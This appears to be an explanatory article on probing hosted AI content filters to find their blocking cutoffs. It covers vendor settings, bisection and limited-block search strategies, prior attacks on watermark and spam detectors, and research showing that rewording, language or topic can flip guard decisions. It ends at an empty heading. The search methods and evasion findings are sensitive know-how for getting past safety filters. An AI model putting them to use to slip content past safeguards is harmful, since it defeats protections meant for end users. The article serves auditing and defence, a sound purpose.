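# Threshold probing of hosted AI content filters: how cutoffs are found, what they reveal, and which defences work

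## How does a hosted content filter decide what to block?

A hosted content filter, which vendors also call a guardrail, is a classifier that a company runs as an online service to flag or block harmful text and images. Businesses that build chatbots, writing tools or customer-service assistants on a large AI model often put a filter between the model and the public, and the big cloud companies offer one alongside the models they sell. The filter scores each item for each kind of harm, such as hate or violence, and blocks the item if the score reaches a cutoff, or threshold. Threshold probing means sending the filter inputs of rising severity and watching which ones it blocks, to find the cutoff. The result is useful to attackers, to auditors who want to check a vendor's description, and to developers who want to know how the filter they bought behaves.

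A hosted filter involves three parties. The provider, such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google, runs the filter. The customer is the developer who builds an application on the service and configures the filter for it. The end user uses that application and may not know it has a filter.

### One message through an application

When a user types a question into a shop's chat assistant, the application sends the text to the provider, whose input filter checks it. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, describes how the filter for its Bedrock model service does this in *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*. All the checks that the customer has switched on run in parallel. If the input fails, the service discards the model's work and returns a message that the customer has configured. If the input passes, the model's answer goes through a second round of checks. The service then replaces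 the answer with a preconfigured message, masks its sensitive parts, or returns it to the application unchanged.

Google's and Microsoft's services have the same two stages but differ at the second. Google clears the text of a blocked answer. Microsoft lets applications stream an answer, showing it piece by piece as the model writes it. In that case, the filter cuts the stream when it detects a harmful passage, so the end user may already have read the beginning. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered and the application receives an error note, so an allowed item has not always been checked.

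A filter can check content at more points when the model works as an agent, calling other software to get things done. Microsoft lists four: the user's input, the call the agent proposes to send to a tool, the content the tool returns, and the final output. Microsoft estimates that each check takes about 50 to 100 milliseconds.

The filter and the model are separate systems. Google's *Safety and content filters* describes the company's filters as a barrier that does not directly influence the model's behaviour, and a filter that blocks an answer gives the model no feedback. The model may also decline a request itself, which can look much the same to the end user as a filter block.

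### Who controls what

The provider controls the classifiers, the harm categories and the definitions of the levels. It also makes some protections mandatory. According to Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, all Gemini models (Google's main family of AI models) have built-in protections against severe harms such as child exploitation, and customers cannot turn them off.

The provider can also change the classifiers. AWS updates them periodically and automatically, and advises customers to keep testing. Google says it does not update the adjustable filter for model versions it has already released, though it may for future versions. A cutoff measured in the AWS service last month may therefore have moved even if the customer changed nothing, while one measured in Google's should hold as long as the application stays on the same model version and settings.

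In January 2026, a Microsoft customer complained in a support forum post, *Content Filter Severity Downgrade* (2026), that the content filter had become less strict. The customer said that inputs it used to block as "high" severity were now passing as "low", although nobody had changed the configuration. But the first example in the complaint is a request in Korean for the latest IT news, so the change seems to have corrected a mistaken block. Korean is not among the eight languages in which Microsoft trained and tested its text filter.

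AWS and Microsoft both let customers choose a setting for each category of harm, with separate settings for the model's input and output. Customers can also have a filter report what it detects without blocking anything. AWS's *GuardrailContentFilterConfig* offers this as an ordinary option, while Microsoft requires customers to get approval to do this for the main harm categories or to switch those filters off. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, customers can also specify a different configuration for each request. Cutoffs therefore depend on the configuration, so two applications on the same service can block quite different things.

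End users control only what they type, and they see only what the developer chooses to show them, such as an apology or an error. The developer usually sees more, and in some services this includes the filter's scores.

### Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

A hosted content filter gives an item a score for each category of harm and blocks the item if a score reaches the threshold for that category. IBM's *AI guardrails to filter content* describes the simplest arrangement, in which the customer picks a threshold from 0.0 to 1.0. A low threshold such as 0.1 catches more harmful content but also blocks safe content, while a high one such as 0.9 lets safe content through along with some harmful content.

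A harmless item that the filter blocks is a false positive, and a harmful item that it allows is a false negative. The table shows how the filter treats eight invented items at three thresholds.

| Item | In truth | Score | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | harmless | 0.05 | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| B | harmless | 0.20 | allowed | allowed | allowed |
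| C | harmful | 0.40 | blocked | allowed (error) | allowed (error) |
| D | harmless | 0.45 | blocked (error) | allowed | allowed |
| E | harmful | 0.60 | blocked | blocked | allowed (error) |
| F | harmless | 0.65 | blocked (error) | blocked (error) | allowed |
| G | harmful | 0.80 | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| H | harmful | 0.95 | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| Errors | | | 2 false positives | 1 of each | 2 false negatives |

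Each of the three thresholds produces two errors, and no other threshold would produce fewer. This is because the classifier ranks some items in the wrong order: harmless D scores above harmful C, and harmless F above harmful E. Moving the threshold only exchanges one kind of error for the other, so the provider needs a better classifier to reduce the total. The best threshold depends on how serious each kind of error is, and it is reasonable to set different ones for a children's homework helper and a crime writer's drafting tool.

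Services differ in whether their scores measure severity or confidence. Severity is how harmful an item is. Confidence, which Google calls probability, is how sure the classifier is that the item is harmful at all. AWS's *Score definitions* defines its severity score as a property of the content, not a measure of how sure the underlying model is. Google's *Safety settings* illustrates the difference with two sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first might have a higher probability of being unsafe, but a reader might find the second more severe. Similarly, friendly insults can score high on probability but low on severity, while a historical discussion that mentions violence can score low on probability but high on severity.

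A filter that blocks on confidence alone can pass a severe item if the classifier's confidence is low, and block a trivial one if its confidence is high. Anyone testing the filter with increasingly severe inputs should also expect that confidence may not rise with severity.

### What three large services let customers set

Microsoft's filter rates the severity of content in four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) as safe, low, medium or high. Safe content always passes. The customer picks the level at which blocking starts, so a threshold of Low blocks low, medium and high content, while a threshold of High blocks only high-severity content. According to Microsoft's list of default policies, the default is Medium for all four categories, for both prompts and answers.

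For each category, Amazon's standard filter rates its confidence that an item is harmful as None, Low, Medium or High. The customer then sets a filter strength. According to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, at Low strength the filter blocks only items it has rated harmful with high confidence, and at High strength it also blocks those rated with medium or low confidence.

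Google's filter gives each category a probability and a severity, both on a four-level scale from negligible to high. Customers who use the Gemini models through Google's cloud interface can choose to block by probability alone or by both scores. Under a setting that blocks only "high", the probability method allows an item with low probability and high severity. The method that uses both scores would block it, if Google's wording that either score can trigger a block is taken literally. Google's cloud console, the web page for the same service, and the simpler interface for individual developers offer only the probability method.

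Google's documentation is inconsistent about the default method. The current guide lists the two-score method, whereas *SafetySetting*, a reference page in documentation that Google no longer updates, lists probability. The guide is probably more reliable. More important for a tester, the adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models. If a developer kept the default settings, the application may have no adjustable cutoff to find, and any block would come from the fixed protections.

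Set side by side, the names of the settings run in opposite directions.

| | Microsoft: severity threshold | Amazon: filter strength | Google: block threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the most | Low | High | Block low and above |
| In between | Medium | Medium | Block medium and above |
| Blocks the least | High | Low | Block only high |

A developer who moves an application from Microsoft to Amazon and keeps the filter setting at "Low" goes from the strictest setting to the most lenient. Microsoft's setting is a threshold, so a low value blocks more, while Amazon's is a filter strength, so a low value blocks less. The two are easy to mix up, and a walk-through on AWS's own news blog describes a filter set to "High threshold" where AWS means high strength.

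Amazon's own products now also differ on whether a higher or lower setting is stricter. In June 2026, Amazon launched a second interface that returns numeric scores and leaves the threshold, and the decision to block, to the customer's code (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows*, 2026). In this interface, a lower threshold is stricter, as AWS's *Example configurations, results, and scores* explains. The severity scores take only six values, from 0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.2, so thresholds of 0.5 and 0.6 have the same effect. Apart from blocking everything, a customer has five distinct cutoffs to choose from.

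Microsoft's documentation reverses the labels for its strictest and most lenient filter settings. In the table explaining the settings, Microsoft describes Low as flagging "content at low severity and higher" but calls it the least restrictive. It calls High the most restrictive, although High flags only the most severe content. Low is the stricter setting because it flags everything High flags and more. The error was still there in June 2026. Microsoft repeats it in its overview of guardrails, and in its configuration guide it advises customers to start restrictive by beginning with "higher severity thresholds", which would start them at the lenient end. In the guide to the older version of its portal, Microsoft correctly describes blocking low, medium and high content as the "strictest" configuration.

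The confusion probably comes from the portal, the website where customers configure the filter. In Microsoft's training exercise *Apply content filters to prevent the output of harmful content*, students raise the setting to the "Highest blocking" level, so a higher setting is stricter, as with Amazon's strengths. In *Azure AI Foundry content filtering documentation does not match content filtering UI*, Kumar (2025) described spending four hours with Microsoft's support staff, who recommended High because they believed it would let more through. Kumar tried High, saw the filter block more, and went back to Low. This is a single report, but it fits the training exercise. At Microsoft, then, a "Low" severity threshold blocks the most, while a "Low" blocking level in the portal apparently blocks the least. A customer in doubt would do better to send a few mild test items than to rely on the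 label.

### What threshold probing is, and what it is not

Kumar changed the setting and watched what happened to the traffic. A prober usually cannot change the setting, so they vary the inputs instead. They rank test items by severity, send them to the filter and record each decision. An input and its reply together are called a query. Suppose the items are graded from 1 to 10, and the filter allows everything up to grade 6 and blocks everything from grade 7 up. The cutoff then lies between 6 and 7 on the prober's scale, which may not match the filter's internal scores.

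Even a clean result of this kind applies to only one category of harm, one configuration, and either the input or the output filter. The customer may have set the two filters differently, so a test of the input filter doesn't measure the output filter. Testing the output filter is more awkward because the prober has to get the model to write the graded items.

Threshold probing is not improper in itself. Google tells customers to test carefully to find the level of blocking that suits them, and Microsoft suggests trying different settings when the filter blocks legitimate content. Customers who follow this advice systematically, using graded items, are doing something close to threshold probing.

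Probing is easy to confuse with gradual escalation within a conversation because both produce a series of increasingly severe messages. In gradual escalation, a person starts with something harmless and moves towards a harmful request in small steps, hoping the earlier turns will make the model more willing to comply. The order of the messages is essential because the last step depends on the ones before it.

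A prober wants to measure the filter without changing it. The order of the queries need not affect the answers, and each query can go into a fresh conversation. In the standard chat interface, for example, Microsoft's filter checks the latest user message for the four harms, so the same message should get the same rating whether it comes first or ninth. But Amazon's new interface accepts either a single message or a whole exchange, and AWS's *Concepts* notes that the position of each message matters, so a prober there would have to hold the surrounding conversation constant. Training a model to resist escalation does not protect a separate filter from probing, because the model never answers a query that the input filter blocks.

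## How many queries does it take to find a cutoff?

Under ideal conditions, a prober can find one cutoff among 100 possible positions in seven queries. If the prober can risk being blocked only once, the same search may take 100 queries. Many commercial filters offer only a few settings for each category of harm, so two queries per category can be enough.

### The ideal case

Imagine 100 test items, numbered from 1 for the mildest to 100 for the most severe. The filter allows the items below a certain level and blocks everything from that level up. The prober wants to find the lowest level that the filter blocks, and can send the items in any order. The query counts below rest on these assumptions:

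- The prober's order matches the filter's, so that item 40 gets a higher score than item 39, and so on up the scale. With real text, the prober has to guess the order.
- The filter has one cutoff for these items, and the cutoff does not move during the search.
- The same item always gets the same reply, whatever the prober sent before. A random threshold breaks this assumption.
- Each reply says only "blocked" or "allowed", and every block comes from the filter and the category under test, not from the model or some other category.
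- The prober knows nothing about the cutoff in advance. It may be at any of the 100 levels, or the filter may block none of the items, which makes 101 possible answers.

A reply that included a score would shorten the search, and so would knowing the service's default setting. The search takes longer or ends at the wrong level if the order is wrong, the cutoff moves, or the replies vary.

Finding a cutoff takes few queries mainly because the possible values lie in order. As Nowak explains in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009), an ordered range of possibilities is easy to halve. Without an order, there may be no query that splits the remaining possibilities in half.

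### Climbing and bisection

The simplest search starts at level 1 and goes up one level at a time until the filter blocks something. This takes up to 100 queries, or about 51 on average if every answer is equally likely. It causes at most one block, because the prober stops at the first one.

Bisection is much faster. The prober tests the middle of the remaining range and discards half of it each time. Suppose the filter blocks only levels 67 and above.

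| Query | Level sent | Reply | Lowest blocked level must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | allowed | 51 to 100, or none |
| 2 | 75 | blocked | 51 to 75 |
| 3 | 62 | allowed | 63 to 75 |
| 4 | 68 | blocked | 63 to 68 |
| 5 | 65 | allowed | 66 to 68 |
| 6 | 66 | allowed | 67 or 68 |
| 7 | 67 | blocked | 67 |

Climbing would have taken 67 queries to reach the same answer, but it would have caused only one block, while bisection caused three. On average, the filter blocks about half the queries in a bisection, since each query tests the middle of the remaining range. A very strict filter blocks a larger share. If it blocked even level 1, it would block all six queries needed to establish that.

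No search can guarantee an answer in fewer than seven queries. Linnartz and van Dijk (1998), in *Analysis of the Sensitivity Attack against Electronic Watermarks in Images*, noted that a public yes-or-no detector reveals at most one bit of information per query. Six yes-or-no replies have 64 (2^6) possible combinations, which is too few to tell 101 answers apart, so a seventh is needed to bring the total to 128. In general, a search over N levels needs log2(N + 1) queries, rounded up.

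The number of queries therefore grows very slowly as the scale gets finer. A scale of 1,000 levels takes 10 queries and a scale of a million takes 20, so a provider gains little by making its scores finer. A prober who climbs, by contrast, needs ten times as many queries when there are ten times as many levels.

### When blocks cost more than queries

Counting every query equally makes bisection look like the obvious choice. For many probers it isn't, because a block can have consequences that an allowed query does not: the provider may slow the account down, suspend it or close it. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, therefore split the cost of a search into two parts:

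cost = (all queries × base cost of a query) + (blocked queries × extra cost of a block)

They also pointed out that finding a boundary with few blocks is the same problem as an old mathematical puzzle, which asks how to find the highest floor of a building from which an egg survives a fall, using only a few identical eggs. A blocked query corresponds to a broken egg. The original puzzle, from a 1996 collection, had two eggs and a 36-storey building, and the answer is eight drops.

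The general solution gives the number of levels a prober can search with q queries if the search must end at the k-th block. Parks and Wills (2022), in *Two eggs any style*, derive it by counting the possible sequences of replies. Each reply is a letter, A for allowed or B for blocked. If the k-th block comes before the queries run out, As fill the rest of the sequence. Every search then becomes a string of q letters with at most k Bs.

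The number of strings with exactly i Bs is C(q, i), the number of ways to choose i places out of q. Adding these up for every i from 0 to k gives the number of different strings, and each string can stand for a different answer. Since N levels have N + 1 possible answers, N is one less than this total. The term for i = 0 is exactly 1, so it drops out:

N = C(q, 1) + C(q, 2) + … + C(q, k)

With one tolerated block, the formula gives N = q, which matches the climbing strategy: 100 levels take 100 queries. With two, it gives N = q + q(q − 1)/2. Thirteen queries cover 91 levels and 14 cover 105, so 100 levels take 14 queries. With three, eight queries cover 92 levels and nine cover 129, so 100 levels take nine.

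The table gives the number of queries that guarantees an answer.

| Blocks tolerated | 3 levels | 100 levels | 1,000 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 2 | 14 | 45 |
| 3 | 2 | 9 | 19 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 13 |
| 5 | 2 | 7 | 11 |
| No limit | 2 | 7 | 10 |

For other sizes, *An O(log N) Time Algorithm for the Generalized Egg Dropping Problem* (Papadopoulos, 2026) proves an approximation. With N levels and a limit of k blocks, if the limit is tight enough to matter, the number of queries is within k of the k-th root of N × k!. For 100 levels and two blocks, the root is √200, or about 14.1.

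The 14-query search starts at level 14. If the filter blocks that level, the 13 remaining queries are just enough to test levels 1 to 13 in order. If the filter allows it, the prober jumps to level 27, then 39, 50, 60 and so on until the filter blocks a level. The prober then tests the levels skipped by the last jump one at a time, starting from the lowest. Each jump is one level shorter than the last because one query fewer remains for testing the skipped levels. If the cutoff is level 67, the filter blocks level 69 on the sixth query, and the prober then tests levels 61 to 67, finishing after 13 queries and two blocks. Equal jumps of 10 levels would take up to 19 queries.

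The best search depends on how much a block hurts the prober. Suppose each block is as bad as making 20 extra queries. In the worst case, climbing is then equivalent to 120 queries (100 plus one block), bisection to 127 (seven plus six blocks) and the two-block search to 54. Climbing becomes better than the two-block search when a block is worse than 86 extra queries, which is plausible if it means losing an account that is hard to replace.

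### Why a provider should count blocks

A limit on total queries can hardly stop a seven-query search, since an ordinary user may send more than seven messages in one conversation. A limit on blocked messages hinders the prober much more than the ordinary user, most of whose messages the filter allows. If a provider cuts the number of tolerated blocks from five to one, the longest search over 100 levels grows from seven queries to 100, and the longest search over 1,000 levels grows from 11 to 1,000.

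To find the exact cutoff, the prober has to get at least one item blocked. If every item passes, they learn only that the cutoff lies somewhere above the most severe one. That may be enough for someone who only wants to get an item through.

The limit on blocks has to be very low to have much effect. Allowing a second block shortens the search from 100 queries to 14, and a limit of five doesn't slow the search at all. A service that suspends an account at its second block still allows two, because the prober receives the second reply. Filters also block harmless items by mistake, so a provider that suspends people after one or two blocks will suspend some honest users. A prober with several accounts can also combine their allowances.

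The number of queries also depends on how the provider counts blocks. Parks and Wills analyse a variant of the puzzle in which the supply of eggs returns to its original size whenever an egg survives. This is equivalent to a service that suspends accounts only for consecutive blocks, so each allowed query resets the count. By their formula, a prober who may cause two blocks in a row can search 100 levels with nine queries, compared with 14 if the count never resets. A running total is therefore a better defence than a count of consecutive blocks.

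Most of the evidence on how many queries get blocked comes from attacks on image classifiers. In these attacks, the attacker tries to alter a particular image as little as possible so that it passes, which is harder than finding one cutoff. Debenedetti and colleagues found that half or more of the queries in existing attacks were blocked, and that attacks designed to avoid blocks could reduce the number of blocked queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3.

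To reduce the number of blocked queries, some of these attacks needed hundreds of times as many allowed queries as before. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025), a follow-up on unequal query costs, argues that the allowed queries can cost more than the blocked ones. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critical review of research on such attacks, argues that even a few hundred blocks are plenty to alert a defender. However, a single bisection over 100 levels causes only three or four blocks on average, which a provider could easily mistake for an ordinary user's bad luck.

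### Filters with four settings

The 100-level scale fits a service whose customers can choose any threshold between 0 and 1, if they choose it to two decimal places. The standard filters from Microsoft, Amazon and Google are much coarser. They have three settings for each category, plus "off", so two yes-or-no replies are enough to identify which of the four is in use.

The prober needs three items, one that the filter rates low, one medium and one high, and sends the medium item first. The reply determines which item to send next.

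| Setting | Medium item | Second item | Blocks caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks low and above | blocked | low: blocked | 2 |
| Blocks medium and above | blocked | low: allowed | 1 |
| Blocks only high | allowed | high: blocked | 1 |
| Off | allowed | high: allowed | 0 |

At two queries per category, Microsoft's four main categories take eight queries for the input filter. The output filter would take another eight, if the prober could get the model to write items at the right severity levels. Amazon's newer interface, whose severity scores take six values, would need three queries per category.

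On such a coarse scale, limiting blocks within one category makes little difference. A prober can send the items in order from low to high and find the cutoff in at most three queries, with no more than one block. A limit that covers all categories together is more useful. An exact answer takes at least one block for each filter that is switched on, so nobody can measure all four of Microsoft's categories from an account that the provider suspends at its third block.

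Knowing Microsoft's default does not help much either. A prober who suspects that a category is set to Medium still needs the same two queries to confirm it, one to check that the filter blocks a medium item and one to check that it allows a low item.

This assumes that the prober already knows how the filter rates the test items. Customers checking their own configuration can often look up the ratings, because some services show them to developers, but an outsider has to estimate them. If the prober mistakes a low-rated item for a medium one, a filter set to block medium and above will allow it, and the prober will wrongly conclude that the filter is lenient or off. Sending several items at each level reduces this risk but takes more than two queries per category.

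### Earlier searches through yes-or-no detectors

People searched for hidden boundaries this way long before hosted AI filters existed. In the 1990s, researchers studied digital watermarks, invisible marks that a publisher embeds in an image or a recording to trace copies or prevent copying. The detector had to be widely available to be useful, for example inside a media player. Anyone who had one could therefore test altered copies to see whether it still found the mark. *Watermark estimation through detector analysis* (1998) considered whether someone could work out the detector's secret from its outputs alone, and how much effort this would take.

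According to *SurFree* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2020), the main ingredients of today's label-only attacks on image classifiers were already in the watermarking literature, which the paper traces back to 1997. One was bisection to find a point on the detector's decision boundary, the set of inputs at which its decision changes.

An early hosted example was the BOWS contest (Break Our Watermarking System), which a European research network on cryptology opened in December 2005. Contestants uploaded altered images to a website, which told them whether the watermark was still there. The site at first accepted 40 requests a day from each internet address, and later up to 5,000. In *Lessons from the BOWS Contest*, Westfeld (2006) used "repeated interval bisection" to measure how much random noise he had to add to an image before the detector stopped finding the watermark.

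Westfeld's results show how the ideal assumptions can fail even with a simple detector. For one picture, the cutoff was 26.7, 26.8 or 31.7, depending on which of three noise patterns he used. When he darkened the same picture instead, the mark disappeared at one brightness but was detectable again at a lower one. He suspected rounding effects or deliberate randomisation. A bisection that assumed a single cutoff would have found one crossing and missed the others.

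The contest also shows that finding a cutoff takes far fewer queries than fully exploiting a detector. Westfeld's best attack, which removed the mark with hardly any visible change, took about 100,000 requests per image. At the original limit of 40 requests a day, one address would have needed nearly seven years to make that many. It could have run a seven-query bisection five times on the first day.

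Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, studied the problem in spam filters. Their hypothetical spammer sends messages to a test account to see which ones the filter blocks. Starting from one blocked and one allowed message, the spammer changes one into the other step by step until the decision flips, then narrows the gap by bisection. Finding the boundary is a first step towards the spammer's aim, which is to get a particular advertisement past the filter with as few changes as possible. In experiments with filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, achieving this aim took a median of between 9,000 and 261,000 queries, depending on the filter and the words the spammer could use. Lowd and Meek left open how well such methods would work against noisy or frequently retrained filters. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) extended the theory to a wider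 family of classifiers and showed that an attacker can find a nearly optimal message without reconstructing the whole boundary.

Watermarking and machine-learning researchers seem to have taken little notice of each other. *Fraternal Twins* (Quiring, Arp and Rieck, 2017) showed that the two fields had been developing similar attacks and defences in parallel, and that some of the defences worked in both.

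By then, label-only attacks on image classifiers were becoming a field of their own. Maho and colleagues describe how the number of queries per image fell from around a million in one of the first papers to a few thousand by 2020, and their own method aimed to use a thousand or fewer. These attacks typically begin by finding a point on the boundary. Bisecting between an image on each side takes about 10 queries to locate that point to within a thousandth of the distance between them. Most of the remaining effort goes into finding a point closer to the original image.

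Bisection works well on images because an attacker can blend a blocked picture with an allowed one in any proportion, so there is nearly always a midpoint to test. It is less convenient for text, because a word is either in a message or not. Lowd and Meek used bisection for filters whose inputs vary continuously, but had to use a different search for words.

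## Does a text filter have a single cutoff to find?

A text filter usually has a single threshold for each category of harm, but it has no single level of severity at which it starts to block. The threshold applies to the filter's own score, and a prober controls only the text. Two texts that a person would call equally severe can get quite different scores, so where blocking starts in a series of test items depends on their wording, language and topic as well as on the threshold. Some apparent blocks come from the model behind the filter, and both the filter and the model can change.

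### One threshold, many crossing points

Suppose a filter takes account of only two properties of a text, each on a scale from 0 to 10: the severity of what the text describes (x) and how alarming its vocabulary is (y). It calculates the score as

score = 0.06x + 0.04y

and blocks everything that scores 0.5 or more. On a graph with x and y as its axes, the texts that score exactly 0.5 form a sloping line. This line is the decision boundary. A prober who raises the severity and keeps the vocabulary constant moves straight across the graph and meets the line at one point, which depends on the vocabulary they chose.

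| Vocabulary of the test items | First severity blocked, threshold 0.5 | First severity blocked, threshold 0.62 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain (y = 2) | 7 | 9 |
| Mixed (y = 5) | 5 | 7 |
| Alarming (y = 8) | 3 | 5 |

With a threshold of 0.5, three careful probers could report cutoffs at severity 7, 5 and 3, and all would be right about their own items. None of them could work out the threshold from their result, because a first block at severity 5 fits a threshold of 0.5 with mixed vocabulary as well as one of 0.62 with alarming vocabulary.

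A real classifier responds to many more than two properties, so its boundary is a surface with many dimensions and may be curved. A series of test items follows one path through this space and may cross the surface several times, as Westfeld's darkened picture did in the watermarking contest. Suppose that, out of ten items, the filter blocks item 4 and items 7 to 10. A bisection tests items 5, 8, 6 and 7, and reports a cutoff at 7. This is a real crossing point, but the bisection has missed the block at item 4, and its four results are consistent with a single cutoff. Testing all ten items would reveal the missed block.

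### How much wording and language matter

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, measured how often a change of wording alone reverses a filter's decision. They tested six open guard models (language models trained as filters) on AI-written answers. A language model paraphrased each answer and discarded paraphrases it classified as changing the meaning. The guards scored every version from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), with a cutoff at 0.5. In one example, a guard scored "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" at 0.98 but scored another polite refusal at 0.41, and so classified it as unsafe.

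When the original answer scored between 0.25 and 0.75, at least one paraphrase reversed the decision in 24% to 83% of cases, depending on the guard. When the guard rated the original safe with high confidence, this happened in less than 1% of cases. A search for a cutoff ends among items that score close to the threshold, where a paraphrase is most likely to reverse the decision.

These rates overstate the effect of a single rewording, because an answer counted if any of its several paraphrases reversed the guard's verdict. The language model that checked the paraphrases was also small, so some may have changed the meaning. But even among answers that the guards confidently rated unsafe, 36% to 75% had a paraphrase that passed. This group was probably small, given round figures such as 50% and 75%.

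Pinneri and Louizos then retrained the guards to give paraphrases similar scores, which cut the average rate of reversals by 45% to 81%. The improvement carried over only partly to styles that the training had not included, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. After retraining, the share of confidently safe ratings that these styles reversed rose from 6% to 10% for the larger version of Llama Guard and from 19% to 27% for the larger version of Granite Guardian.

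Language can have a similar effect. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested 19 guards that check each action an AI agent proposes to take. They translated the user's request into five languages and left everything else, including the proposed action, unchanged. As a control, they made trivial spacing changes to the English request. Across the nine smallest guards, a French translation changed decisions 1.5 percentage points more often than the control on average, and an Amharic one 4.4 points more often. Some shifts were much larger, such as one request in Turkish for which a guard went from blocking 12% of the proposed actions to blocking 92%.

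The error rates of the strongest commercial models changed by about one point at most. But one of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, made the same decisions when it did not see the request at all, so the request's language could hardly have affected it. A content filter has to judge the translated text itself, so these results may understate how much language affects its decisions.

### Topic can matter more than harm

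The largest body of evidence on commercial services comes from *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), which tested five moderation services with more than five million queries in 2024. All five missed more hate speech when it was implicit, relying on stereotypes or coded language instead of slurs. Amazon's service missed 8% of the hateful texts in a collection of online comments, but 52% in a collection of mostly machine-written implicit hate speech. For Perspective, a service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, the figures were 21% and 75%. The collections also differ in other ways, such as text length. Still, a prober who used open insults would probably find a much lower cutoff than one who used insinuation.

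Merely mentioning certain groups can also trigger a block. Hartmann and colleagues gave Google's text moderation service 400 texts about Jewish people, half of them harmless. It flagged 385, so at least 185 of the 200 harmless texts were flagged. A prober who used such texts would see even harmless ones blocked and might conclude that the threshold was very strict, when the filter was mostly reacting to the subject.

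Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, isolated the effect of topic with 450 pairs of requests. The requests in each pair cover the same subject in similar terms, but one asks for harmful help and the other for help with legitimate work, such as analysing malicious software after an attack. Schwarz used these pairs to test simple classifiers that read the internal activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) of five open language models. He trained the classifiers on ordinary harmful and harmless requests, and set each threshold to catch about 95% of the harmful ones.

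On the main set of 70 pairs, the classifiers gave the harmful request the higher score in 83% to 93% of pairs, so they detected some of the difference. But the thresholds separated harmful from harmless requests very poorly, catching 94% to 100% of the harmful ones while also blocking 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. On a standard set of 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous, the same thresholds blocked at most about 1%.

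Choosing new thresholds on the matched pairs still left an average error rate of 23% to 33%. For three of the models, Schwarz also trained classifiers on the pairs, and the error rate fell to between 4% and 11%. The training data therefore seem to be a large part of the problem. Some developers now train guards on such pairs. The training data described in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), for example, include more than 155,000 harmless counterparts to harmful prompts.

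Schwarz did not test hosted filters, so his error rates may not apply to them. But probers can use his design to add a control, pairing each test item with a harmless item on the same topic with similar vocabulary. If the filter blocks both, the blocked test item is weak evidence of how much harm the filter allows.

### Whose order of severity?

Even with the topic and style held constant, the prober's ranking may differ from the classifier's. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 4,000 prompts and answers that human annotators, helped by a language model, had sorted into five levels of severity. The researchers drew the line between acceptable and harmful at three different levels, and chose a new threshold for each guard each time. If a guard ranked items as the annotators did, changing its threshold would be enough to adapt it to each new line.

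Most guards did not score consistently across definitions of harm. The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful items caught with the share of blocks that were correct, on a scale of 0 to 100. On prompts, Qwen3Guard scored 83 under the strictest definition and 67 under the loosest, while WildGuard fell from 79 to 59.

Part of this drop occurs because F1 tends to fall when harmful items are rarer. Half of the items count as harmful under the strict definition, but only a quarter do under the loose one. A filter that blocked everything would score 66.7 under the strict definition and 40 under the loose one. Llama Guard 3 did no better than that on prompts under the strict definition, scoring 66.7. On answers, however, Qwen3Guard did worst under the strict definition and about ten points better under the loose one, which the rarity of harmful items cannot explain. Qwen3Guard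 seems to rank some levels of severity better than others. The guard that Ding and colleagues trained to score severity was steadier on prompts, with scores between 78 and 84.

Classifiers trained on severity still have trouble distinguishing small differences. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) describes a family of text and image guards that rate items on a five-level risk scale. The largest guard put 71.5% of items at the correct level and 96.6% within one level, so the paper warns against reading much into very small differences in score.

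A seven-query search over 100 levels therefore gives a more precise result than the items can support. A prober can probably be confident that the filter will score item 80 above item 20, but not that it will score item 41 above item 40. Testing several items at each of a few widely spaced levels would give a less precise but more reliable result.

### What a score of 0.7 means

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90% of the decisions it makes with 90% confidence are correct. Researchers measure the mismatch by grouping decisions of similar confidence and averaging the gaps between each group's average confidence and its accuracy. This average gap is called the expected calibration error.

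In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured calibration error for nine open guards on 12 datasets. For prompts, the average error ranged from 14% for the best guard to nearly 29% for the worst. Error also varied widely between datasets, from 9% on one to 68% on another for the original Llama Guard. The guards were generally overconfident, and several made most of their decisions with more than 90% confidence.

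*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared four guards with six general-purpose language models on the same items, about 200 from each of several safety benchmarks. The guards had a lower average calibration error (13%, compared with about 20% for the general models) and raised fewer false alarms. But two of the four guards, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, missed 35% and 50% of the harmful items. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, which explains many of its misses. A filter may not block even severe examples of a harm outside its categories, in which case there is no cutoff to find for that harm.

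Poor calibration alone does not stop a prober from finding a crossing point. Stretching or squeezing all the scores keeps the items in the same order, and a prober who sees only "blocked" or "allowed" never sees the scores. Poor calibration does make the threshold harder to interpret. If a classifier is overconfident, a threshold of 0.7 on its confidence score will block some items that are less than 70% likely to be harmful, though the customer who set it may expect it to block only items that are at least 70% likely to be.

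Overconfidence also makes the threshold harder to identify. If nearly all items score below 0.1 or above 0.9, thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7 produce almost the same decisions. An outsider cannot tell which threshold is in use without finding some of the rare items that score between 0.3 and 0.7, though for most purposes the difference would hardly matter.

### Did the filter block it, or did the model refuse?

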